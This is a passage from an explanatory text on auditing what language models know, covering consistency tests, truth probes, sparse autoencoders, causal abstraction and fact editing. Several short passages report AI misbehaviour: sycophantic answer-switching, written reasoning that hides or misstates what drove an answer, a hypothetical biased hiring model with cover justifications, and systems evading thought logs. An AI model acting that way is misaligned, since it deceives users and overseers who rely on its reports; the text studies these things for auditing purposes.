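If a system knows something in Newell's sense, the wording of the question should not matter. Gu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, using 350 families of five questions. A typical base question gives the rule that if it is raining then the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. One variant replaces the rule with its equivalent, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Another asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. Others reverse the expected answer or change only the phrasing. A model passes a family only if it answers all five questions correctly.

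| Model, April 2026 | Base question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

A model fails a whole family if it gets any of the five versions wrong, so the right-hand column looks worse than it is. A model that got each version right 90% of the time, with errors falling at random, would pass 0.9⁵ = 59% of families. But the errors did not fall at random. GPT-5.4-mini kept its answer in 98.7% of families when only the phrasing changed, and in 72.4% when the rule was turned round. A sound and complete engine would give the same answer to both forms of the rule.

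Extra reasoning reduced errors on some families of questions and increased them on others. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 50% to 94% on families with stacked negations but fell from 92% to 20% on families about "all" and "some". It began replying "Cannot be determined" to questions that had definite answers, 119 times out of 250. An auditor who tested only the negations would have reported a clear improvement.

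Everyday rewording can also change a model's results. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rephrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, the newest of them from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 families. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points, but up to 23% of questions got a different verdict after rephrasing, and in up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases, at least two versions got conflicting results. Some of these differences may come from paraphrases that changed the question's meaning. Human checkers agreed that 92% to 98% of pairs had exactly the same meaning, depending on the dataset. If each of five paraphrases had a 4% chance of changing the meaning, 18% of sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. However, Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking did not change their conclusions.

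A simpler requirement is that the probabilities a model gives to "true" and "false" for the same statement add up to 1. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), when the models were shown the relevant evidence, the probabilities added up to exactly 1 for 215 of 288 pairs with a Qwen model and 210 of 288 with a Llama model. About a quarter of the pairs were inconsistent. For every model, this mismatch was larger than the effect of paraphrasing.

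Failure on reversed questions most closely resembles the fault in the taxi that could reach Marin County but not return. A model trained on a fact in one direction may fail when asked for it in the other, which researchers call the reversal curse. The reversed question has to be fair, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two names does not always give a valid inverse. "Every ferry is a boat" does not support "every boat is a ferry", and a model that accepted the second would be making a different mistake.

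The taxi lacked only a sentence saying that *Links* works in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found nothing like that sentence in the networks they studied. Networks trained by some methods answer reversed questions correctly, but only when the training makes them predict the fact's first name as well as its second. Even then, the internal evidence suggested that the network stored the two directions as separate entries. The experiments compare training methods, so they are a poor guide to how often the leading models now fail. They give an auditor a reason to test both directions, because a correct answer in one may not depend on what the network stored for the other.

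None of this rules out a knowledge level. Newell always regarded that level as an approximation, and people contradict themselves too. But the evidence does suggest ascribing knowledge one question at a time, after asking each question in several forms. The philosopher David Chalmers sensibly takes a stable answer to suggest a belief, whether true or false, and an answer that changes with the prompt to suggest no settled belief.

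### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using a system's weights and activations, as well as its behaviour, to find its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot, or assigning a probability of 0.5 to its being hot. In the 1970s the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis disagreed over how to work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. Davidson allowed the interpreter only the stranger's behaviour, while Lewis allowed every physical fact about the stranger. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but a developer can record every weight and activation in a language model.

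An auditor would need to identify the concepts a system is using, the proposition they form, and whether the system holds that proposition as a belief, a goal, or a supposition. The concepts alone would not be enough, because a system with "kill" and "humans" both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. An auditor who found the whole proposition "the loan is refused" inside a bank's model would still need to know whether it was a forecast or an aim.

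Chalmers's central challenge is to build a thought-logging system, a program that takes in the facts about another system and lists that system's attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess player records the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A fuller version would link each entry to the entries that led to it, much as MYCIN's history tree linked a conclusion to its rules.

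MYCIN's engine worked from rules, and its history tree recorded how it used them. A thought log would resemble that tree, but it would be one program's interpretation of another. This difference matters for auditing because the log could be entirely wrong without affecting the behaviour of the system it describes.

Chalmers discusses several obstacles and expects the work to take decades. One obstacle is that a full list of beliefs would never end, because anyone who believes that it is hot also believes that it is hot or raining, and so on. He suggests logging only active judgements, or only the most important ones.

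Explaining why an internal state means one thing rather than another is harder. Some theories base meaning on the information the state carries. If a pattern of activations appears whenever the text concerns Marin County, it may represent Marin County. Other theories base meaning on how the system uses the state, so strengthening that pattern should make the model write about Marin County. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither approach is complete. Theories based on information work well for perception but badly for abstractions such as democracy, and those based on use often leave several interpretations open. Meaning may also depend on the system's surroundings, as in the greenhouse, where a symbol stood for the north vent because of the wiring.

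Current tools for reading activations mostly test for beliefs that researchers have chosen in advance, and they work poorly for goals. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer could serve as a log, but it can leave out or misstate what led to the answer. Chalmers adds that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade a log.

Chalmers defines a broader class of attitudes that do not require a mind, in reply to philosophers who object that only something with a mind can have beliefs. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, whatever else is true of it. Attitudes of this kind are enough for an auditor, who wants to know what the system will do and why. The definition leaves open how much internal structure a system needs to have them. Some philosophers hold that a real belief needs an internal part that expresses it, perhaps a sentence in an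 inner language. A follower of Dennett might accept such a part as sufficient but would not require it.

### Marr's levels applied to language models

An auditor who wants to avoid arguing about belief can use Marr's levels, which describe the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the machinery that runs the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) matches methods from psychology and neuroscience to each level.

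| Marr's level | One method | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Work out from the training task where errors should occur, then test there | GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is commoner in text |
| Algorithmic | Give the model a word-association test designed for people | GPT-4 often matched "Julia" with home and wedding and "Ben" with office and salary, though it warned against stereotypes when asked directly about women as managers |
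| Implementation | Copy activations from one run into another and see whether the output changes | Certain components let a model pick up a pattern from the text in front of it |

The GPT-4 figures are old, but the reasoning behind the counting test still helps in choosing test cases. A model trained to predict text may do worse when the right answer is an unusual string, even in a task where frequency should make no difference. The association test gives reason for caution about ascribing beliefs from direct questions alone. Both tests suit a black-box audit because they don't need access to the model's internals. Copying activations requires a white-box audit.

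Ku and colleagues put artificial units and their weights at the implementation level, where Marr put toothed wheels and transistors. They also acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels. One can replace the program in a knowledge-based system and keep the sentences it uses, but one can't separate a network's knowledge from its processing in this way, because the weights are both what it has learned and how it computes.

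Logic can still describe a network from outside, even though none of these levels is the logical level. Griffiths and colleagues argue that a system of symbols may correctly characterise the problem a network solves while the network only approximates it, without using symbols. An auditor might find that a model treats bridges as working in both directions in 99% of tests and record this as a rule. The rule would summarise the tests accurately, but the auditor could not reason from it as from a stored sentence. A sound inference engine that starts from ten true sentences always reaches a true conclusion. If a conclusion depends instead on ten rules that each hold 99% of the time, and their exceptions are independent, all ten hold together only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

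### Whether rules are more transparent than networks

That contrast supports the old view that logic-based systems are usually more transparent than statistical ones, because anyone can examine their axioms and sometimes prove how they will behave. Luke Muehlhauser summarised this common view in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Testing a system from outside gives some confidence, but it covers only a few of the possible inputs. For example, a sorting program can be fast on a thousand random lists and very slow on one rare arrangement, and a person reading the code could have predicted the slow case.

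Muehlhauser then asked whether the advantage holds for larger systems. A system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables joined by probabilities) with 200 nodes. He was less sure about a comparison between 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes, and suggested that one can at least query the Bayesian network for the probabilities it assigns.

Defenders of logic can reply that ASK is exactly such a query, and that axiom pinpointing traced the finger amputation error in SNOMED CT to its source. A sceptic can answer that this helps only after someone has noticed the bad conclusion. Reading every rule does not reveal what the rules do together, and even a small knowledge base can allow too many combinations to check one by one. Both are right, because size makes it much harder to rule out unknown errors but only slightly harder to trace a known one.

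Muehlhauser also doubted whether "logic-based" and "statistical" are the right categories, since one can express the same probabilistic model in either form. Systems in either category can be transparent or opaque. A decision tree learned from data can be a short list of questions that a doctor can read, while MYCIN's drug-selection code was hand-written but still opaque. A Bayesian network whose nodes match no human concept may be as opaque as a large neural network. It is better to classify systems by whether a person can take one part, understand what it means and check it separately. Most rules pass this test and most individual weights fail it, as does a rule whose parameters are called P1 and P2.

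His remaining question was how much transparency belongs to the system and how much to the tools for inspecting it. Language models have an excellent interface in one respect, because anyone can question them in English. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that researchers have learned more from careful questioning than from studying the models' internals. Questioning revealed the reversal curse, and also showed that asking a model to reason step by step improves its mathematics. In their view, work on the internals has largely confirmed what people already suspected, and some of its popular tools are unreliable. They suggest that researchers who met an intelligent alien would learn things from playing cards with it that they would miss by dissecting it.

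The argument is convincing for discovering what a model can do, but weaker for an auditor who has to say what a model will never do, because questions cover only the cases someone thinks to ask about. Proofs about rules are limited too, since, as Muehlhauser notes, they are only as good as the designers' foresight about the conditions of use.

Better tools would narrow the gap between rules and networks without removing it. An auditor who sees a rule from ONCOCIN in a viewer can open the file and confirm that the rule is there. If a tool's output indicates that a network represents the bridge as closed, the auditor has no such file to check and has to test the tool as well as the network.

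## Looking for readable knowledge inside a neural network

Several tools can turn a network's activations into something a person can read. An auditor can use the sentences of a knowledge-based system as a standard for judging what these tools find. Each sentence has a definite content, the sentences combine in regular ways, the system uses them to produce its behaviour, and together they cover what it knows. A network whose internal states had these four properties would also have a logical level.

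*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes criteria for when a model has an internal mark that separates the sentences it treats as true from those it treats as false.

| Test | How the taxi's *Links* sentence passes | Nearest criterion for a truth mark |
|---|---|---|
| Content | It makes one claim, which can be true or false | Accuracy: on well-settled facts, the marks are mostly right |
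| Combination | "Not", "and" and "or" work with it as with any other sentence | Coherence: the marks on related and reworded sentences agree |
| Use | The taxi's route depends on it | Use: the model relies on the marks when it chooses its output |
| Coverage | It sits in a store with everything else the taxi works from | Uniformity: one way of reading the marks works for every subject |

Accuracy is the criterion that matches the logical level least closely, because a knowledge base full of false sentences still has a logical level. Those false sentences are also the ones an auditor most wants to find. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should explain part of a model's success, and because finding the marks of belief inside a model requires some statements whose truth is already known. Once a method works on those statements, they hope to use it to find the model's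 mistakes.

In one example of use, a model advises someone to take an umbrella out in the rain. Researchers find the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push them towards "false". If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using its internal mark of whether that sentence is true.

All four criteria come in degrees, and even a mark that met them fully would not provide a logical level. Like ASK, it would return a result only for a sentence that the auditor supplies. It would not list the sentences itself, so the auditor could not use it to find a belief that nobody thought to ask about.

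### Probes for truth

The usual way to look for such a mark is a *linear probe*, a small formula that researchers fit to a network's activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built theirs in four steps:

1. They gave a model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false.
2. At each layer they recorded the activations at the final full stop, where the model can have gathered information from the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that gives 4,096 numbers per layer.
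3. They subtracted the average of each number over all the training statements.
4. They fitted a weight to each number so that the weighted sum, *z*, came out high for true statements and low for false ones. The formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns *z* into a probability.

With only two activations, the weights might be 2 and −1. If a statement's activations are 1 above average and 1 below it, *z* is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, and the probe gives a 95% probability that the statement is true. Researchers call the list of weights a *truth direction* because moving the activations in that direction raises the probe's score.

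Poulis and colleagues then tested each probe on other kinds of statements. They measured how often a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and always ranking the false statement higher scores 0. The probe for simple city statements was nearly perfect from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 it scored close to 0 on negated statements, rating "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. In those layers the direction mostly reflected a mix of truth and whether the sentence contained a "not". By the middle layers the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts joined by "and".

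Probing for truth became unreliable when statements required counting. Judging "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" requires only knowing where each city is and counting the ones in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore held some information about the right answer, but in a different direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. The models had between 2 and 9 billion weights, so larger ones may do better.

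The wording of the statements doesn't explain the probes' good scores. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a program given only the wording predicted truth at close to chance on most of the standard datasets. Other explanations are harder to exclude. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on settled facts, "true" coincides with "easy to verify online" and with "believed by most Westerners". Probes for these three properties would give the same results until someone used them on a disputed question, which is when an auditor would need them.

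In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes cover different kinds of statement in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's statements but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. The researchers collected these lies by asking the model science questions, asking again as a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer, and keeping the cases in which the model switched to that answer. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them, so a shared direction exists. However, finding it required examples of sycophancy, and an auditor can't know which other kinds of falsehood are missing from the training data.

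Ying and colleagues also tested whether a model uses these directions to answer questions. They added truth directions to the internal computation of a smaller Llama model while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type. On average, directions specific to one subject raised this ratio by about 5%, while the shared direction lowered it by about 7%. The direction that tracks truth most widely may therefore be one the model doesn't use to answer questions. However, both effects were small, and the test may be unfair to the shared direction, because it also reflects sycophancy and the questions were purely factual.

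Truth probes do well on content for simple statements and can handle some combinations. The evidence that the network uses what they detect is weak. They fail on coverage because someone has to supply every sentence they assess.

### Features and circuit graphs

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rebuilds each list of activations from a few components, called features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers train it to keep the rebuilt list close to the original while leaving nearly all the features at zero, which doesn't require the auditor to supply anything.

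Suppose a model's activations at some word are (2, 1, 3). One feature adds (1, 0, 1) and another adds (0, 1, 1). With the first at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, they sum to (2, 0, 2) + (0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3), which matches the activations exactly. Another language model then reads passages in which each feature is strong and writes a label for it, such as "bridges" or "closures". The label can mislead a reader in the same way as the name NORMALCOUNTS in ONCOCIN.

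A *circuit graph* links features across layers. If "Golden Gate Bridge" has strength 2 and its connection to a later feature, "Marin County", has weight 0.5, it contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to that feature. Researchers calculate these contributions for a particular prompt and draw the largest as arrows leading to the answer. The result looks like MYCIN's history tree, but an arrow shows the size of a contribution in one run, whereas a rule applies to every case that meets its conditions. The graph also omits any of the network's activity that the features fail to reconstruct.

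Features pass the content test only for concepts, and a list of active concepts doesn't show which proposition they form. The list also leaves out beliefs that aren't active at the moment. Chalmers distinguishes currently active judgements from beliefs that are merely available, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. A network would hold active judgements in its activations and available beliefs in its weights.

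Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, measured whether features help anyone predict what a model will do. One case involves a line of code defining a function, randomNum(max, min). Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model Gemma-3-27B wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the inputs were named *a* and *b* instead of *max* and *min*, Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30. A sound inference engine would give the same answer with either pair of names.

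An AI investigator found thousands of such behaviours and tested between 5 and 15 prompt edits for each. Each edit yielded a claim of the form "this edit would change the behaviour". The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some runs, the model could also consult a sparse autoencoder up to five times, each time getting labels for the 15 strongest features at each of up to 32 tokens, for a maximum of 2,400 labels per claim.

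The predictor did no better with the labels than when it read the conversation alone. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. It was also the same after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

This is evidence against using the labels as a substitute for sentences, but it does not show whether the network uses the features. A "range" feature adds little when the text already contains the word "max". The predictor also could not strengthen or remove a feature and see how the output changed, because that would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The same kinds of tools had helped auditors in earlier tests, where they had to find a behaviour that researchers had trained a model to hide.

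### Descriptions of activations in words

Two newer tools produce English sentences, which look more like a logical level than a list of labels does. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The auditor selects part of a conversation, the tool copies the activations from that part into the oracle, and the auditor might then ask, "Does the model expect the bridge to be open?" A *natural-language autoencoder* turns an activation into an open-ended description without needing a question. Like any autoencoder, it compresses its input into a form from which the input can be rebuilt, in this case a passage of English.

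Karvonen and colleagues gave the same predictor each of these tools in turn, with the same limit of five consultations. Neither tool improved its predictions overall. Some outputs improved the predictor's answers, for example when one revealed that the target model had memorised an association. Others missed the relevant information or were misleading, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

The descriptions nearly always mentioned both what the edit altered and the behaviour in question, but they rarely connected the two. Among the claims where the edit did change the behaviour, a model acting as judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the natural-language autoencoder's outputs. A description might mention parameter names and a wrong range without linking them. MYCIN's rule 543, by contrast, states which conditions lead to which organisms.

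The describing model could also use its own knowledge of bridges and code to fill out a vague activation with a plausible guess. An auditor could check for this by preparing two conversations that differ in one fact, such as whether the bridge is open, and seeing whether the descriptions differ in the same way. To test whether the target model uses the information described, the auditor would have to alter the activation to match a different description and check whether the model's output changes accordingly. Until a tool passes both tests, its descriptions are best treated as leads for further investigation.

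### The model's own written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text passes the content test more easily than any pattern of activations, since anyone can read it, and its sentences combine as English sentences do. It is less clear whether the text passes the test of use.

A model produces its reasoning one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for every later token. The answer can therefore depend on the reasoning, as it did in Smolin and Wilder's experiment on kidney disease. But the original prompt also remains in the input, so something in the prompt can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

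Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what influenced its answer by planting a hint in the prompt. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question, but switches to B when the prompt adds that a professor favours B. If the stated reasoning supports B from the facts and never mentions the professor, it omits something that affected the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more worrying case, in which a model interviews job applicants, relies on their race or gender, and justifies its recommendations on other grounds.

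Hints are convenient because researchers know in advance what to look for, but good results on them may not carry over to other settings. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hase and Potts in which a method for more faithful explanations gained 35 percentage points in the hint setting and 2 points on general benchmark questions. In their own search, run on models that reason in writing, Karvonen and colleagues found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even after reading the reasoning. In some cases, the reasoning clearly misstated what had determined the answer.

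Training may help models identify what influenced their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict, from their own conversations, whether a given edit would change what they had done. The models improved substantially on new behaviours and on hint tests, which the training had not included. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and more mixed results.

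A model's written reasoning covers only what it happened to write for one prompt, so it can't replace a knowledge base. But an auditor can use it to choose an experiment. If the reasoning mentions a patient's age, for example, the auditor can change the age and check whether the answer changes. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that fully investigating one behaviour costs one or two dollars, so an auditor who can run the model has little reason to accept an explanation without testing it.

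### Causal abstraction

All four methods give the auditor a proposed description of what the network is doing. *Causal abstraction* is a formal test of whether such a description matches the network. The auditor makes a change in the network and the corresponding change in the description, then checks whether the results still correspond.

In symbols, let L be the network and H the higher-level description. A translation τ turns states of L into states of H, and ω turns each change *i* to the network into a change to the description. The description passes if, for every such change,

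τ(result of running L with change *i*) = result of running H with change ω(*i*)

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a small case based on a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of items, and the question is whether the pairs are alike in the sense that both match or both differ. The proposed description has three steps:

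1. Decide whether the first two items match.
2. Decide whether the last two items match.
3. Answer yes if steps 1 and 2 gave the same result.

The network takes four numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄, each 0 or 1. Its first layer computes *h*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, *h*₂ = *x*₂ − *x*₁, *h*₃ = *x*₃ − *x*₄ and *h*₄ = *x*₄ − *x*₃, and replaces any negative result with 0. The later layers take the absolute difference between *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₃ + *h*₄, subtract 0.99 times the sum of all four *h* values, and again replace a negative result with 0. A final value of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no.

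Under the proposed translation, *h*₁ and *h*₂ hold the result of step 1: they are equal exactly when the first two items match. In the same way, *h*₃ and *h*₄ hold the result of step 2. To test this, we run the network on one input but replace *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their values from another input.

| Run | Input | *h*₁, *h*₂ | *h*₃, *h*₄ | Final value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | no |
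| Second input | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | no |
| First input, with *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the second | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 − 1.98, replaced with 0 | yes |

The description predicts this. In the first input, the last two items differ. The swap brings in "the first two differ" from the second input, so both pairs count as differing and the answer should be yes. Neither input gives that answer by itself. The answer is wrong for the first input because the swap makes the network represent the first two items as different when they match. There are 16 possible inputs, so testing step 1 completely takes 16 × 16 = 256 swaps, and testing step 2 takes another 256. An exact match also has to hold when both results are swapped at once.

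In trained networks, one piece of information usually spreads over many units. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extended the theory to such cases. Researchers swap combinations of activations rather than single ones. For example, activations of 3 and 1 have a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. Replacing the sum with 10 from another run and keeping the difference gives activations of 6 and 4. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task with the two pairs, no grouping of individual units fitted the three-step description, but a rotation did, forming combinations much like these.

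A program called distributed alignment search looks for suitable combinations by adjusting them until the swaps give the outputs the description predicts. Researchers must specify what they expect each combination to stand for. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between two models under matching changes does not by itself show where each higher-level variable is in the lower-level model.

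### When several descriptions fit

A network can pass this test for more than one description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to answer yes when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are at least two ways to work that out:

1. At least one input is 1, and it is not the case that both are.
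2. The first is 1 and the second is 0, or the first is 0 and the second is 1.

Two procedures can always agree on the answer but go through different intermediate facts. In a knowledge base, an auditor could look up which one the designers had used. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate procedures on their neural network and found 159 ways of locating one or the other in it, with at least one for each procedure. All 159 scored perfectly on the swap tests.

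They also worked in the opposite direction, looking for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85 such circuits. On average, a circuit's units could be read as logical steps in about 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits.

The problem grew with network size. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. This gives some reason to hope that language models allow fewer rival descriptions, but nobody can enumerate the possibilities in a language model to check.

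Researchers call this a failure of *identifiability*, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one description. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether that matters. Classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different things but predict the same results, and physicists use whichever is convenient. An auditor who only needs predictions can do the same, provided the descriptions give the same predictions for the cases of interest. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for credit decisions. If a bank's network can be described as relying on income or as relying on postcode, and both descriptions pass every test, the bank can't honestly tell an applicant which procedure it "actually applied", which the Court of Justice requires it to do.

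### Whether the test is too easy to pass

A translation flexible enough to find spread-out information can also produce a match that depends little on the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every network matches every procedure for its task. The main conditions are that the network solves the task and that its layers lose no information about the input.

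The experiments went further than the proof. In one task, language models had to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed procedure uses the order of the names to pick the right one. With a flexible enough translation, the swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time in models whose weights were still random. Those models could not do the task, so the predicted effects must have come from the translation. Translations restricted to rotations and similar linear combinations came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model.

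Restricting the translation is therefore a possible remedy, but it assumes networks store information in linear combinations, and some evidence suggests they don't always. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that its consequences are less serious than they seem. A translation that passes gives someone real control over the network's output, so in a minimal sense the network carries out the procedure. Their example is a circuit that works out the final answer about the two pairs directly, and compares the first two items without using the result. Under a suitable translation, even this circuit counts as following the three steps. They think this description lacks explanatory value, which they would judge by whether it predicts new cases. A child who really follows the three steps with shapes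 and faces, for example, should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down. The theorem doesn't guarantee such predictions, because its translations can depend on knowing every input in advance.

That is a good reply to the case of the random networks, where a translation fitted to known inputs has no reason to work on others. It is less effective against a newer objection from Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), who showed in *Parasite Features* that false descriptions can pass with translations only slightly more flexible than rotations, and on test sentences not used in the fitting.

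In one deliberately absurd description, a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. The language model Pythia-1b doesn't follow this rule, but it has one direction in its activations that separates "man" from "woman" and another that controls whether "is" or "are" comes next. A translation can link the two directions.

A simplified version with sums and differences shows how. Suppose the gender activation is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the verb activation is −1 for both, which means singular. The sums are −4 and 2, and the differences (gender minus verb) are −2 and 4. We put the sum from "woman" into the run for "man" and keep the difference from "man". A sum of 2 and a difference of −2 give a gender activation of 0 and a verb activation of 2. The verb becomes plural, as the absurd rule predicts, although both original sentences were singular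 and nothing in the network connects gender to verbs.

The same thing can happen with a more believable rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 to the tens column, while 18 and 11 need no carry. If Llama-3.1-8B stores the carry as a separate fact, then swapping "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a translation under which such swaps worked. They then deleted the two dimensions of the activations that the translation relied on. The model's accuracy at addition went from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two dimensions at random. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the supposed carry to add. It isn't proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

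For a genuine feature, such as ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could line up with the one that controlled the verb, whereas in the two parasitic cases the directions were at right angles. If a description scores high on swaps, an auditor can ask for both the geometry and deletion checks before treating it as an account of how the network works.

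## Correcting one mistaken belief in a neural network

When an auditor finds a false belief, the owner of a knowledge-based system can correct it by rewriting the sentence that states it. A language model has no such sentence, so its developers have to change its weights or supply the correction from outside. Either way, the correction should also change whatever depends on the old belief and leave everything else unchanged.

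### What a correction should do

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief revision in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that their theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything those sentences entail. A revision must accept the new sentence, keep the set consistent and give up no more beliefs than necessary. Replacing the new sentence with a logically equivalent one must not change the result.

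In symbols, the revision of beliefs *K* by a sentence *p* is

*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

The agent first removes enough beliefs that the rest no longer entail "not *p*", then adds *p* and everything that now follows.

Suppose the taxi's knowledge base contains four sentences:

1. The ferry runs every weekday.
2. Today is a weekday.
3. Whenever the ferry runs, the ticket office is open.
4. The bridge is open.

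A passenger reports that the ticket office is closed. Sentences 1, 2 and 3 together entail that it is open, so the taxi has to give up at least one of them. Giving up any one is enough, and sentence 4 can stay.

| Sentence given up | Is the ferry running? | Is today a weekday? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes |

All three revisions are consistent and give up only one stored sentence, yet they lead to different advice for the passenger. The theory leaves the choice to a *selection function*, which ranks what is most worth keeping, and choosing well requires knowledge about ferries. A common guideline is to keep general laws and give up single facts, but here that would make the taxi conclude that today is not a weekday. It is more likely that today is a public holiday, which would make sentence 1 false.

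Some logicians also dispute the requirement that an agent accept every new sentence. The passenger may be standing at the wrong door, for example, and an agent with good reasons for its existing beliefs might do better to reject the passenger's report.

### A rank-one edit

Many current methods for editing facts in language models descend from ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced. Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. To find where the model GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, the researchers ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" in three ways:

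1. They ran the prompt normally and recorded the activations.
2. They added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. They kept the noise but restored the recorded activations at one token and one layer, then measured how much of the lost probability returned.

Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came through the feed-forward parts, so Meng and colleagues treated a feed-forward matrix as a lookup table. Its input, the *key*, identifies the subject, and its output, the *value*, carries facts about the subject.

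ROME changes the matrix *W* to

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Here *k* is the subject's key, averaged over several texts, and *v* is a value, found by a search procedure, that makes the model give the new answer. The difference *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the desired output and the current one. *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and its inverse steers the change away from directions those keys use heavily. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.

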